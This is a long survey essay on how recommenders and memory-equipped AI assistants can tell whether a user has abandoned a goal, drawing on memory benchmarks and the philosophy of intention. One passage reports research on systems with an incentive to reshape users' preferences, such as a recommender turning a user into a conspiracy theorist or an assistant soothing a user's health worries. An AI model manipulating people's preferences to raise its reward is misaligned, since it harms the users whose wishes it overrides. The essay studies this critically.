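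Zvi and Kaminka's *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* proposes algorithms that learn how much repetition of each item each person will accept, and space the repeats accordingly. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) treats heavy use as a cause of declining interest. If that is why someone's visits are becoming less frequent, the system should give them a break from the subject instead of suggesting a new subject.

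Kapoor, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *A hazard based approach to user return time prediction*, predicted when people would return to a service as a whole. They used the Cox model, a standard method in medical statistics, which starts with a return rate that depends on the length of the absence, then raises or lowers it according to the person's past behavior. The estimate also includes people who are still away, counting each absence as at least as long as it has lasted so far. But the model doesn't predict what people will come back for, such as whether a listener who returns to Last.fm every day will again play the jazz she used to love.

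### Using returns to separate value from impulse

The recommenders described so far treat clicks and plays as signs of what people want, but people also click on things they wish they hadn't. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate what people want from what they click on impulsively by looking at when they come back. They borrow the psychological distinction between a fast, impulsive "System 1" and a slower "System 2" that considers long-term goals. They propose that a session of clickbait may bring someone back within hours, but a useful session keeps bringing them back for longer.

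They express this as a Hawkes process, in which each visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits:

visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is a base rate and s is the time since each past visit. On average, a session directly prompts α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, respectively.

In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues mostly set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. The table shows how much a mostly impulsive session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) and a mostly useful one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) each add to the daily visit rate if we measure time in days.

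| Time since the session | Mostly impulsive | Mostly useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Half a day | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both sessions prompt half a visit on average, so the number of visits wouldn't distinguish them, but the timing of the visits does. Each person has one vector for impulse and one for usefulness, and how well these match the items in a session determines α₁ and α₂. Once the system has estimated both vectors, it can rank items by usefulness alone.

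Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the standard method of fitting such models recovers all of these numbers. The proof assumes that what the system shows in a session doesn't depend on the timing of the person's earlier visits. A recommender that drops a topic because someone has been away violates this assumption. The sessions must also vary enough to cover every way tastes can differ. If a music service never plays folk, nobody can estimate from return visits how much a listener values it.

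More fundamentally, the mathematics can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but it can't determine which is good for the person. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one is, and acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. But a gambler may return for years to a site that is ruining him, and a site that helps someone find an apartment has served her well even if she doesn't visit it again until she moves.

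They tested the method only on simulated data generated from the model itself. In these tests it recovered the hidden preferences, and ranking by estimated usefulness served the simulated user much better than ranking by engagement. They split the record into blocks of 1,000 sessions, and a daily visitor would take nearly three years to fill one. For real services they suggest pooling people who behave alike. Nobody in the simulation had a goal that lapsed for a season, so the tests don't show how the method would handle the skier.

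### When a topic drops out of view

The items a recommender shows partly determine the evidence it receives. Suppose our skier, while he is still interested, clicks on one in ten of the ski items he sees. If the store shows him twenty and he clicks on none, that is some evidence that he has lost interest, because it would happen only 12% of the time if he hadn't. If the store shows him no ski items, the lack of clicks is no evidence either way. A system that counts only clicks records zero in both cases, so even when it has shown him nothing, it may rank ski equipment lower and then treat the continued lack of clicks as confirmation that he has lost interest.

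This feedback loop can distort a profile even when a person's tastes never change. Suppose someone likes jazz and folk equally, and a music service has recorded one click on each. The service picks the genre of each recommendation at random, in proportion to past clicks. If she clicks on jazz first, the service recommends more jazz, which leads to more jazz clicks. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, jazz is equally likely to end up with any share of the recommendations between 0 and 100%. There is a one in five chance that one of the two genres ends up with less than a tenth of them.

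Exponential decay makes the problem worse. If each new click also shrinks the weight of all earlier clicks by a fixed percentage, one genre eventually takes over almost completely. Luck determines which one, and she will then appear from the service's records to have given up the other.

Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies in which recommenders led people to a narrower selection of content over time. Kapoor describes experiments by Lathia and colleagues in which popular recommendation methods kept producing very similar lists as they took in newer data. These findings don't show how many people still wanted what had disappeared from their recommendations.

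A store can start by recording what it showed as well as what people clicked on, so that it can distinguish a rejected topic from one it didn't show. It can also give more weight to actions that don't depend on its suggestions. If the skier types "ski boots" into the search box, he breaks the loop himself. PaperFlow lets readers request a topic, upload a paper or edit their profile, and uses these actions as evidence. But many people won't search for something they have half forgotten, so the store also needs to show old interests again occasionally.

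It can do this with only a few items if it picks the right moment. Suppose that in November, people who still ski click on 30% of the ski items they see, and other people click on 2%. The store shows our customer six ski items during the month. If he still skis, the chance that he clicks on at least one is 88%, compared with 11% if he doesn't. If he ignores all six, the odds that he has stopped skiing rise more than sevenfold. In July, when even skiers might click on only 3%, six ignored items would raise the odds by about 6%. A store that ran this test in summer would learn almost nothing and might wrongly conclude that a skier had given up skiing.

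Choosing some of these items at random, both for people the system has classified as no longer interested and for everyone else, would also show how often the classification is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues picked every item at random in their simulations. A real store can't fill the whole page that way, but it could fill one place in a hundred.

### Changing what people want

Even a well-timed reminder may change the interest it is meant to measure. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure alone can make people like something more, at least until they get bored. If the skier clicks on ski boots after seeing six advertisements for skiing, he may have wanted to ski all along, or the advertisements may have made him want to.

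Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and scores the first round −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later round +100. The total over ten rounds is 800. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives in each round will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two rounds ahead, although the original Bob would never have wanted this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by trial and error to maximize total engagement have the same incentive.

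The numbers are invented, and an incentive doesn't prove that any deployed system acts on it, but the argument applies directly to goals that people give up. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging good habits. If Alice then gives up the goal and is content, the assistant would be correct to record it as abandoned, even though it caused her to give it up.

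A recommender could do the same without any such training. If the department store stops showing ski equipment to someone who skis only now and then, he may miss a season, let his friends go without him and lose the habit. The store would have been wrong when it guessed that he had lost interest, but a year later he would have lost it. Because the store measures accuracy by comparing predictions with later behavior, it would count the guess as correct.

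A system that judges everything by what the person wanted at the start gains nothing by changing his later wishes, but Carroll and colleagues show that it has an incentive to keep them from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. An assistant that kept judging its work by what Ruth wanted in January would have an incentive to keep her interested in Spanish after she would otherwise have moved on.

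Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing. For a recommender, even doing nothing is hard to define. The store's front page has room for perhaps twenty items, and either including or leaving out a pair of skis may affect whether he skis this winter.

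## Can assistants with long memories tell that a goal has lapsed?

The recommenders described so far store a person's interests as numbers, while an assistant built on a language model usually stores them as sentences. In January, Ruth's assistant might have saved "Ruth is learning Spanish" and "Ruth wants a conversation partner every Tuesday evening". A recommender can give a click less weight as it ages, but these sentences read the same in October as in January.

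A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers give it a separate memory. A program, often a language model itself, reads each conversation and writes short statements about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT may do this after every message and Claude at the end of a session. Instructions that people have extracted from such products suggest that the products usually insert all the statements about a user before each new conversation. A statement about Ruth's Spanish would then be included even when she asks about her taxes.

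When there are too many statements to paste, the system turns each one into a vector, giving similar vectors to texts about similar things. It does the same with the new request, then retrieves the statements whose vectors are closest to the request's, perhaps twenty of them.

### Why old goals come back

Suppose Ruth asks for help with a concert program in June and mentions that her choir rehearses on Tuesdays. Before the next booking, the assistant searches its memory for "Spanish conversation partner, Tuesday". The January statement matches almost word for word, while the remark about the choir shares only the day. The search ranks the old goal first, and would do so even if the statement were ten years old, because similarity doesn't depend on dates. The events that end a goal often have little to do with its subject, so a search for the goal tends to rank them low.

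Memory systems lose some information before any search takes place. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* that three widely used ones often removed the context of a preference and stored it as a general rule. If Ruth said she wanted weekly lessons because she was moving to Valencia, such a system might save only "wants weekly lessons". It would then have no record of the move, even though she would be entitled to stop the lessons if the move were called off.

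Dabas and colleagues studied irrelevant preferences rather than outdated ones. In one of their scenarios, the memory that a user skims novels led an assistant to choose a "quick" check before merging a large product catalog. Across eight models, memories like this shifted an average of 38% to 83% of the critical settings toward a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to provoke as many of these shifts as possible, so the figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. They do show that a memory can change an assistant's actions even if the assistant never mentions it.

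An obvious remedy is to let memories fade. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a design in which each memory has the weight

e^(−(d/c)^k)

where d is the time since the system last retrieved the memory, c sets how fast it fades, and k sets the shape of the curve. The system deletes or archives a memory once its weight falls below a threshold. With c at 90 days, k at 1 and a threshold of 0.2, that takes 145 days. If the assistant last looked up Ruth's Spanish goal on April 30, it would remove the goal around September 22, just as her evenings became free again.

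However, if the assistant looks up the goal every Tuesday to make a booking, d never exceeds a week and the goal never fades, even if Ruth gave it up in May. The formula depends on how often the assistant uses a memory, which is a poor guide to whether Ruth still wants to learn Spanish.

### Remarks that make a memory out of date

An assistant could do better than this if it understood what the user tells it later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. In each scenario, a later remark is incompatible, given ordinary knowledge of the world, with what an earlier remark led the assistant to believe, but nobody says outright that the old belief no longer holds. The paper's term for this is *implicit conflict*.

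In the main example, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work every day and asks what gear to buy. Months later, he says that he broke his leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. He doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then plans his commute shouldn't suggest that he cycle.

The broken leg is an example of a *propagated conflict*, where a new remark about one thing, his health, implies a change in another, his commute. In a *co-referential conflict*, both remarks are about the same thing, as when a user says that she lives in Seattle and later that she is setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The benchmark has 200 scenarios of each type.

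Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, they would be:

- Does the user still cycle to work? The assistant has to recognize that he probably doesn't.
- Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? The assistant has to challenge the assumption in the question.
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? The question mentions neither cycling nor the leg, and the assistant has to take the injury into account unprompted.

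Language models wrote the scenarios from a list of 104 everyday attributes, including long-term goals, and the researchers reviewed each scenario. They expanded the two remarks into short conversations and placed these among 48 unrelated ones, making a history about as long as a novel. They also removed any conversation that might give another clue, so the assistant had to find and interpret one remark.

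Another language model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and when it disagreed it was usually too strict.

### Knowing it and still getting it wrong

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several of the systems. LightMem stores and retrieves statements for a language model, here GPT-4o-mini. The other systems in the table received the conversations directly.

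| System | Same subject: asked directly | Same subject: old state assumed | Same subject: everyday task | Propagated: asked directly | Propagated: old state assumed | Propagated: everyday task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
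| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other existing systems. When both remarks were about the same subject, it recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% of the time if the question was worded as though nothing had changed. The information was available to it in both cases. Its scores fell again when it had to work out how one change affected something else.

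The newest models in this test came out in February and March 2026, so the scores don't set a ceiling for later ones.

In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem correctly answered Austin when asked where the user lived, but when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, it supplied them. Its records show that the process broke down in the search, which had ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best memory about Austin tenth.

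When a question asked directly about the old state or assumed it still held, the twenty memories LightMem retrieved included the remark that had changed things 77.5% of the time. But for direct questions, the old memory ranked first in 88% of cases and the new one in 5%. When the question assumed the old state, LightMem failed 99% of the time even if the new evidence had been retrieved.

LightMem had an earlier chance to fix the problem, when it compared each new memory with the most similar old ones to see whether any needed changing. The outdated memory was among the three it recalled in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that the memory needed an update in only 3.3% of those cases. It therefore caught the conflict at this stage in about 2% of all cases. Most of the misses came from the judgment rather than the search.

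Chao and colleagues looked for a similar step inside two Qwen models, which read the conversations directly. They measured attention, or how strongly a model draws on one part of a text while processing another. While reading the later conversation, the models drew on the earlier one hardly more than on unrelated conversations next to it. They seemed to combine the two only when a question arrived, and correct answers on everyday tasks tended to go with more attention to the later conversation. Attention doesn't prove what caused an answer, but the result fits the scores, because the wording of a question can easily sway a model that hasn't already worked out what is true.

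One of the LightMem scenarios resembles Ruth's situation. A user who normally saw friends on two evenings a week started working night shifts and had only one evening free. When asked whether the user could commit to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday evening, LightMem advised against it. But when asked to schedule two meetings with friends, it mentioned the shifts and was still judged to have failed. An assistant that is told every Tuesday to "book this week's partner" faces a request like the scheduling one, because the instruction is worded as if Ruth still wants a partner.

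### Settling the matter when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that decides what a new remark implies for old memories as soon as the remark arrives. In the cyclist's case, it would work roughly like this.

1. It files each memory under one of ten areas of life, such as "routine and transport", and then in a narrower slot, such as "current commute mode". Some slots hold one value and others hold several.
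2. After the conversation about the accident, it extracts what is now true of the user, that he has a broken leg, and files it under health and mobility. If that slot already has an entry, it decides whether to refine or replace it.
3. It looks for older memories that the injury might affect. It searches the area the remark is about, then other areas that common sense suggests, here transport, and finally a small selection from everywhere else in case it has missed something.
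4. A language model decides whether each of these memories should be kept, marked as stale, replaced, or left as unknown. The cyclist's commute is a good candidate for "unknown", since he can't ride but hasn't said how he will travel. CUPMEM archives stale memories instead of deleting them.
5. When a request comes in, CUPMEM identifies what the request takes for granted and checks it against these decisions. It then lets the model answer only from memories that are still in force. If someone asks for a new cycling route to the office, it blocks the assumption that he is riding there.

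CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% overall, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 8.7%. Most of the improvement came from direct questions, where CUPMEM scored 91% and 89% on the two types of conflict, and from questions that assumed the old state still held, where it scored 78% and 75%. On everyday tasks it scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. These tasks are the closest of the three to ordinary use, since people rarely ask an assistant whether its memories are out of date.

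Chao and colleagues designed both CUPMEM and the benchmark, STALE. They say they created CUPMEM's slots without using the benchmark's list of attributes and fixed them before the evaluation. But they developed the method in response to failures they had seen on STALE, and they report no results for it on any other benchmark. CUPMEM also cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. They call it a targeted prototype and note that its fixed slots limit it to certain parts of a person's life.

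### A broken leg is not a change of heart

The cyclist may want to ride to work as much as ever. His goal is frozen, and he will probably return to it when the cast comes off. STALE rightly counts "cycles to work every day" as out of date, because it describes his behavior, which has changed. But the memory "wants to get fit by cycling to work" could be true throughout his recovery.

None of CUPMEM's four labels means "on hold". Its slots allow for short-term goals and constraints on them, so it could in principle record that he can't ride until his leg heals. But if it marks the goal itself as stale, an assistant following that label would stop suggesting cycling gear, and the label would give it no cue to start again in the spring. CUPMEM keeps stale memories in an archive, so it could restore the goal if he mentioned cycling again.

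STALE doesn't test that return. For each scenario, the researchers set the questions on a date when the new remark should still apply, and moved the date if it didn't. This was sensible, because the correct answer might otherwise have been out of date too. But it means a system can score 100% without ever recognizing that an obstacle has gone.

The benchmark also contains no scenario in which the old memory is still valid. An assistant passes the direct question if it acknowledges that the old state may no longer hold, so one that always answered "possibly not" would pass in all 400 scenarios without reading the later remark. One that doubted every assumption would probably do well on the second test too. CUPMEM did best on these two tests. Its lower score on everyday tasks may only reflect the limits of GPT-4o-mini, but STALE doesn't measure how many valid memories CUPMEM would discard.

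Some of the inferences it rewards would be risky to rely on. In one example, a user has gotten used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be spending three weeks in the desert, as Ruth did in Mexico. The researchers rejected scenarios with too loose a connection, but an assistant that drew such conclusions freely would often be wrong about people who are traveling.

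The second test has a similar problem if we apply it to real conversations. In the benchmark, an evaluator asks the misleading question and refers to "the user". If Ruth herself asked in September which Spanish lesson to do tonight, her question would be good evidence that she had started again. The assistant should believe her, even if it had marked the goal as stale in July.

### Tests that penalize forgetting too much

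A fairer test would take away points for both errors. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, present a benchmark, Memora, that does this. It simulates a week, a month or a quarter of conversations for ten invented professionals, who have changing preferences, activities and goals, such as keeping to a budget. Each question comes with a list of current facts that a good answer should include and a list of outdated ones that it should leave out. The score for one question is:

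max(0, P − λ(1 − A)), where λ = f / (p + f)

P is the share of the p current facts that the answer includes, and A is the share of the f outdated facts that it avoids.

Suppose Ruth has three current goals, has dropped a fourth, and asks the assistant to summarize her goals. If it lists all four, it scores 0.75, because P is 1, A is 0 and λ is 1/4. If it omits the dropped goal and one current goal, it scores 0.67. If it lists nothing, it scores 0.

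In general, leaving out a current fact lowers the score by 1/p, while including an outdated one lowers it by 1/(p + f). Whenever there is something to forget, the formula therefore penalizes false abandonment slightly more than false persistence. Uddin and colleagues don't claim that this weighting reflects how much each error harms users. It may be about right for the cyclist, but a goal left out of a summary is easy to correct, whereas an unwanted course may cost Ruth money every month.

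The benchmark tested four language models and six memory systems on three kinds of task, with a maximum total score of 300. Outdated memories lowered the memory systems' scores by an average of 18.2 points over a simulated week and 29.5 over a quarter. For the language models without a separate memory or extra reasoning, the loss fell from 32.6 points to 17.8. It fell because the longer histories no longer fit into the models' input, so some outdated facts were cut off along with current ones, and not because the models' judgment improved.

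The researchers also examined 75 wrong answers from the best memory systems. Of 25 bad recommendations, 16 relied on an outdated memory. For example, one system recommended a historical biography to a reader who had moved from nonfiction to contemporary novels. Of 25 errors in recalling facts, 18 occurred because the system found only some of the information it needed. A system that can't find a goal acts as if the user had dropped it, even though it hasn't inferred that she did.

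Memora's users state their changes in the conversations, so the systems have less to work out than in STALE. In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 requests and gave each one four different histories, so that a request's wording alone couldn't reveal the right decision. Depending on the history, the assistant should use a memory, ignore it, update it or ask the user. The four decisions were equally common, so an assistant that always ignored its memories would be right 25% of the time.

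Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 44.0% of the 160 cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 54.8%. They rarely got all four versions of a request right. Neither is a leading model, and they only had to choose a label, not act on it. Still, unlike STALE, this test measures whether a model can tell a memory it should drop from one it should keep when the request is exactly the same.

The experiment is also relevant to CUPMEM, which uses similar labels. Asking the models to write down whether a memory was active, outdated, superseded or unclear before they decided made no statistically significant difference. Explaining the four categories helped by 9 percentage points for Llama and 5 for GPT-OSS, but each category pointed to one right decision, so the explanation may have partly revealed the answers. If labels alone help so little, CUPMEM's advantage may come mainly from keeping outdated memories away from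 the model that writes the answer.

A benchmark from October, in *PACMI* (2026), tests more directly for excessive forgetting. Each of its 100 cases has six earlier memories and one piece of new evidence. Three of the memories form a chain, in which the first supports the second and the third uses the second. For Ruth, the chain might be that she is moving to Valencia, that she therefore needs Spanish, and that she has booked a partner for Tuesdays. If the move falls through, the other two memories become doubtful. Another of the six memories is related to the chain but still valid, which for Ruth could be that she likes Spanish films. A system that discarded everything to do with Spain would wrongly discard that memory too.

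PersistBench mainly tests memories that are irrelevant or biasing, as in the study of tool settings, rather than out of date. Among 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% when a memory from one part of the user's life could intrude on another, and 97% when a stored belief could lead the model to agree with the user. The researchers had searched for cases that would cause failures. They also included 100 cases where the assistant needs its memories, to catch systems that avoid failure by ignoring them. GPT-5.2 failed least often on the two main tests, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the memories were needed, so a model's success at ignoring unhelpful memories is a poor guide to how well it uses necessary ones.

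### Learning from behavior as well as conversation

Ruth's assistant sees her calendar and payments, but the histories in STALE and Memora consist of conversations. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds records of what people browse, search for, order and review. Its 56 invented users have more than 2,000 preferences in total, and the agents have to arrange deliveries, restaurant visits and travel for them. Between tasks, a preference may appear, change or become inactive. The agents have to infer this from new records, some of which are irrelevant or misleading.

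The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and could read the whole history, averaged 50.3% and succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of tasks. The same model's average fell to 45.4% when it relied on a memory it managed itself, and to 43.0% with retrieval by similarity.

Even when the researchers gave the agents the correct preferences for every task, the Claude models averaged only 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in acting on preferences that the agents already knew. The overall scores combine this difficulty with failures to notice a change, and only those failures would show whether an assistant can detect a lapsed goal. The scores therefore don't mean that the agents missed half of the changes in what people wanted.

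The agents were also poor at finding out what they didn't know. On tasks where they had to notice that something was missing and either ask the user or look it up, the Claude models averaged 27.4%, compared with 46.0% on the other personalized tasks. They often went ahead without the information. Ruth's assistant would need to ask instead, since it could learn more from questioning her in June than from another month of her records.

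### When the user says nothing

All of these benchmarks give the assistant something new to interpret. In STALE it is always a remark, and Chao and colleagues list gradual drift without a triggering remark among the situations they leave out. A high score would show that an assistant can understand the significance of a broken leg or a new apartment, but not how it would interpret four months without a Spanish lesson.

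CUPMEM's design has the same limitation. It reviews old memories only when a new conversation triggers a review. If Ruth stops talking to the assistant in May, the review never happens. If she keeps talking about her taxes and her choir, the review happens but may find nothing relevant to Spanish. Either way, "Ruth is learning Spanish" stays active, much as the estimate from Geib and Goldman's formula stays the same while a person does nothing. Chao and colleagues compare memory to the hidden-state models that statisticians use, but those models update their estimate every week, even when there is no new evidence.

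An assistant could combine the two approaches. It could store the date of Ruth's last lesson with the goal, estimate from her usual pace how surprising the gap has become, and adjust that estimate based on her later remarks. If she mentioned that the choir performs in December, for example, it would have reason to expect her absence to last until then. It could also run the calculation on a schedule, rather than waiting for her to start a conversation.

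Testing such an assistant would require a different kind of benchmark. STALE can mark each answer right or wrong because its scenarios contain a remark that rules out the old state. Four months of silence rule out very little, so a test that accepted only "yes" or "no" would reward lucky guesses. The new benchmark would have to accept a probability, or a question to the user, as an answer. The assistant that said 60% would be doing well if about six in ten of the people it gave that figure for had given up.

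## What settles whether a goal was really abandoned?

Suppose Ruth's assistant estimates a 60% chance that she has given up Spanish, and a year later somebody wants to score a thousand such estimates. The scorer has to know which of the thousand people had given up. The assistant had to estimate because each person's records fitted both possibilities, so the scorer needs better evidence. But first the scorer has to decide what fact about Ruth would make it true that she gave up.

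Whether a person has abandoned a goal depends on what a goal is, and there are at least three candidate answers. If a goal is a disposition to act, it ends when she stops taking good opportunities to pursue it. If it is a commitment, it ends only when she changes her mind. Or having a goal may just mean that she would say she has it if asked.

### Wanting something while asleep

On all three accounts, Ruth must still count as wanting to speak Spanish when she is asleep or doing her taxes. Philosophers call this a *standing desire*, as opposed to an occurrent one, which is on her mind at the moment. Most desires are standing desires. Ruth can want to learn Spanish through a week in which she never thinks of it, just as a lump of sugar is soluble while it sits dry in the bowl.

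We test whether the sugar is soluble by putting it in water. To test Ruth's desire, we would need an occasion that should prompt it, such as an invitation to a dinner where everyone will speak Spanish, on an evening when she is free and rested. If she feels no pull toward the dinner and doesn't mind missing it, that is some evidence that the desire has ended, though it would take the same reaction on several such occasions to make the evidence strong.

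When she can't act on a goal, her feelings about losing the chance to pursue it also indicate whether she has given it up. If she hears in the middle of exam season that her conversation service is closing for good, she will be sorry if she still wants to learn and indifferent if she doesn't. Her calendar and payment records would show neither reaction.

### A disposition to act

Edvardsson Björnberg (2016), in *Setting and Revising Goals*, treats having a goal as being disposed to do what brings it closer. This disposition is weakest for a desire, stronger for a goal, and strongest for an intention. "I'd like to practice the violin for 14 hours this week, but I won't" makes sense, but "My goal is to practice for 14 hours this week, but I won't" sounds wrong.

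On this account, Ruth still has her goal if she spends three weeks in Mexico or an exam takes up all her evenings, because she has no good opportunity to take a lesson. If the exam ends and she then has sixty free evenings in a row without taking a lesson, she has given up. The account is attractive for an assistant because it can count free evenings in a calendar.

People who put things off make this difficult. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes a smoker who would rather give up soon than not give up, but also prefers smoking the cigarette in front of her to resisting it. She can satisfy both preferences by smoking this one and quitting afterwards, and she can reason the same way about the next. Ruth could spend sixty evenings like this, watching television each night and sincerely meaning to start tomorrow. She would still pass the violin test,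 because she never says she won't do it.

A defender of the account could reply that evenings with tempting television are not good opportunities. But then hardly any evening would be a good opportunity, and no amount of inaction would be evidence that the person no longer had the goal. The defender could instead say that a want with no effect on sixty evenings is only a wish. That seems harsh after one summer but fair after ten years, and the account gives no way to tell when in between the goal ended.

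### A commitment

Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) starts from the fact that people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later plans. They could not manage either if they kept reconsidering their decisions, so Bratman treats keeping an intention as the default and asks what should prompt someone to reconsider it.

Some discoveries oblige a person to reconsider, such as learning that her plan is impossible, since nobody can rationally intend to do something she believes she can't do. Others, such as a further reason to do what she already meant to do, give her no cause to. Still others fall in between and might lead her to reconsider. Bratman imagines arriving at a theater to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, or learning on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby.

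Reconsidering may not be worth the trouble even when it would change Ruth's mind. Suppose she hears of a slightly better language course in June. If she thought it through she would switch, but she would have to compare the two courses, find new partners and rearrange the evenings she has already planned. Bratman holds that she does better to carry on if the trouble of reconsidering outweighs the benefit of switching. People seldom work this out explicitly. They rely on habits of noticing some news and ignoring the rest, and Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve the person over time.

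Edvardsson Björnberg applies this approach to goals and sorts the reasons for reconsidering one into those about its achievability and those about its desirability. Ruth has a reason of the first kind if she learns that she can't reach the level she wants before her move to Valencia, and one of the second kind if the move is cancelled or she comes to care more about music. Neither kind of reason is decisive, because pragmatic, moral and symbolic considerations also count. For example, she might have promised a Colombian friend's mother that they would talk properly one day.

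An assistant can often see reasons like these, and it may know about the canceled move before Ruth's friends do. But having a reason to reconsider a goal doesn't mean that a person has reconsidered it, and Bratman's account predicts that people will leave many such reasons unexamined.

Ruth may also change her mind without any reason of this sort. Under Cohen and Levesque's strict definition, a committed agent drops a goal only after a change of belief. But Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, holds that an intention binds a person until she repudiates it, and that she can repudiate it without a reason. If Ruth gets bored one evening in May and decides she is done with Spanish, she has abandoned the goal.

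A decision like that gives the scorer an event and a date, but not everyone makes one. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's account needs an addition to cover plans people abandon without reconsidering them. If Ruth gradually stopped studying Spanish over a summer, there may be no day on which she gave it up, and a researcher who requires a date will have to make one up.

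### What she would say if asked

The remaining proposal is that Ruth still has the goal if she would say so when asked. This easily handles the case where she has forgotten about Spanish but would be glad of a reminder. By this test she still has the goal, even though she has ignored every opportunity since May.

Asking is a less reliable test for goals that a person still holds only because she hasn't reconsidered them. Suppose Ruth has been absorbed in her choir, hasn't thought about Spanish for months, and would drop it if she did. On Bratman's account, she still intends to learn it. If the assistant asks whether she does, she will think about it and sincerely say no, but she will have decided this only because the assistant asked. The table shows where the three accounts disagree.

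| What is true of Ruth | Disposition to act | Commitment | What she would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exam fills every evening until December, and she means to resume then | Held | Held | Held |
| She has been free all summer and always means to start tomorrow | Given up | Held | Held |
| She spends her free evenings singing and would drop Spanish if she thought about it | Given up | Held | Given up |
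| She decided in June to stop, but is embarrassed to admit it | Given up | Given up | Held |

If we count only sincere answers in the last row, we assume a further fact that her words report, because an answer is sincere when it matches what she thinks. This is a good reason to treat what people say as evidence of a goal rather than as the goal itself.

The commitment account seems closest to what people mean by giving up a goal, and the other two are most useful as evidence about the commitment. The commitment account is weakest in the third row, where Ruth's commitment is an odd one because it lasts only as long as she doesn't think about it. An assistant that keeps paying for the course is relying on a commitment she would disown as soon as she considered it.

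### When a lapse feels like a decision

Holton's work on weakness of will suggests that even if only a change of mind ends a goal, Ruth may not know whether she has changed hers.

*Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) describes the traditional view, on which a weak-willed person acts against her own judgment of what is best. She can tell that she is lapsing because she disagrees with what she is doing. Holton instead thinks weakness of will is being too ready to revise a resolution, by which he means an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. If she drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals to her more, she is merely fickle. If she resolves to work this evening because she knows she will be tempted not to, and then changes her mind because of that temptation, she is weak-willed.

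Breaking a resolution isn't always weakness of will. Holton imagines resolving to go two days without water just to see what it feels like. After one day the thirst is far worse than expected, and holding out would be stubborn rather than strong. Weakness of will is therefore an *unreasonable* revision of a resolution, and you can't tell from a log whether a revision was reasonable. Suppose Ruth resolved in January to join her Tuesday calls even when she was tired. If she stops in May because she is about as tired as she had foreseen, she is weak-willed. If she stops because her father has fallen ill and she is more exhausted than she had ever imagined, she probably isn't. The calls stop in both cases, and she may still want to speak Spanish, since the resolution was only a means to that.

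On this view a lapse is a kind of change of mind, which explains why it can feel like one. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, describes Holton's later explanation of how it happens. People can often foresee that they are about to give in. They also want to think well of themselves, and it is uncomfortable to believe both that they ought to hold out and that they won't. They can easily escape this discomfort by ceasing to believe that they ought to. Liberman thinks this doesn't explain why they expected to give in, and answers that temptation makes there seem to be reasons for doing the tempting thing. Ruth, tired on a Tuesday, may think that everyone she will meet in Valencia speaks English anyway. That may be a sound point she had overlooked, or it may have occurred to her only because she wanted to go to bed, and the two would feel much the same to her.

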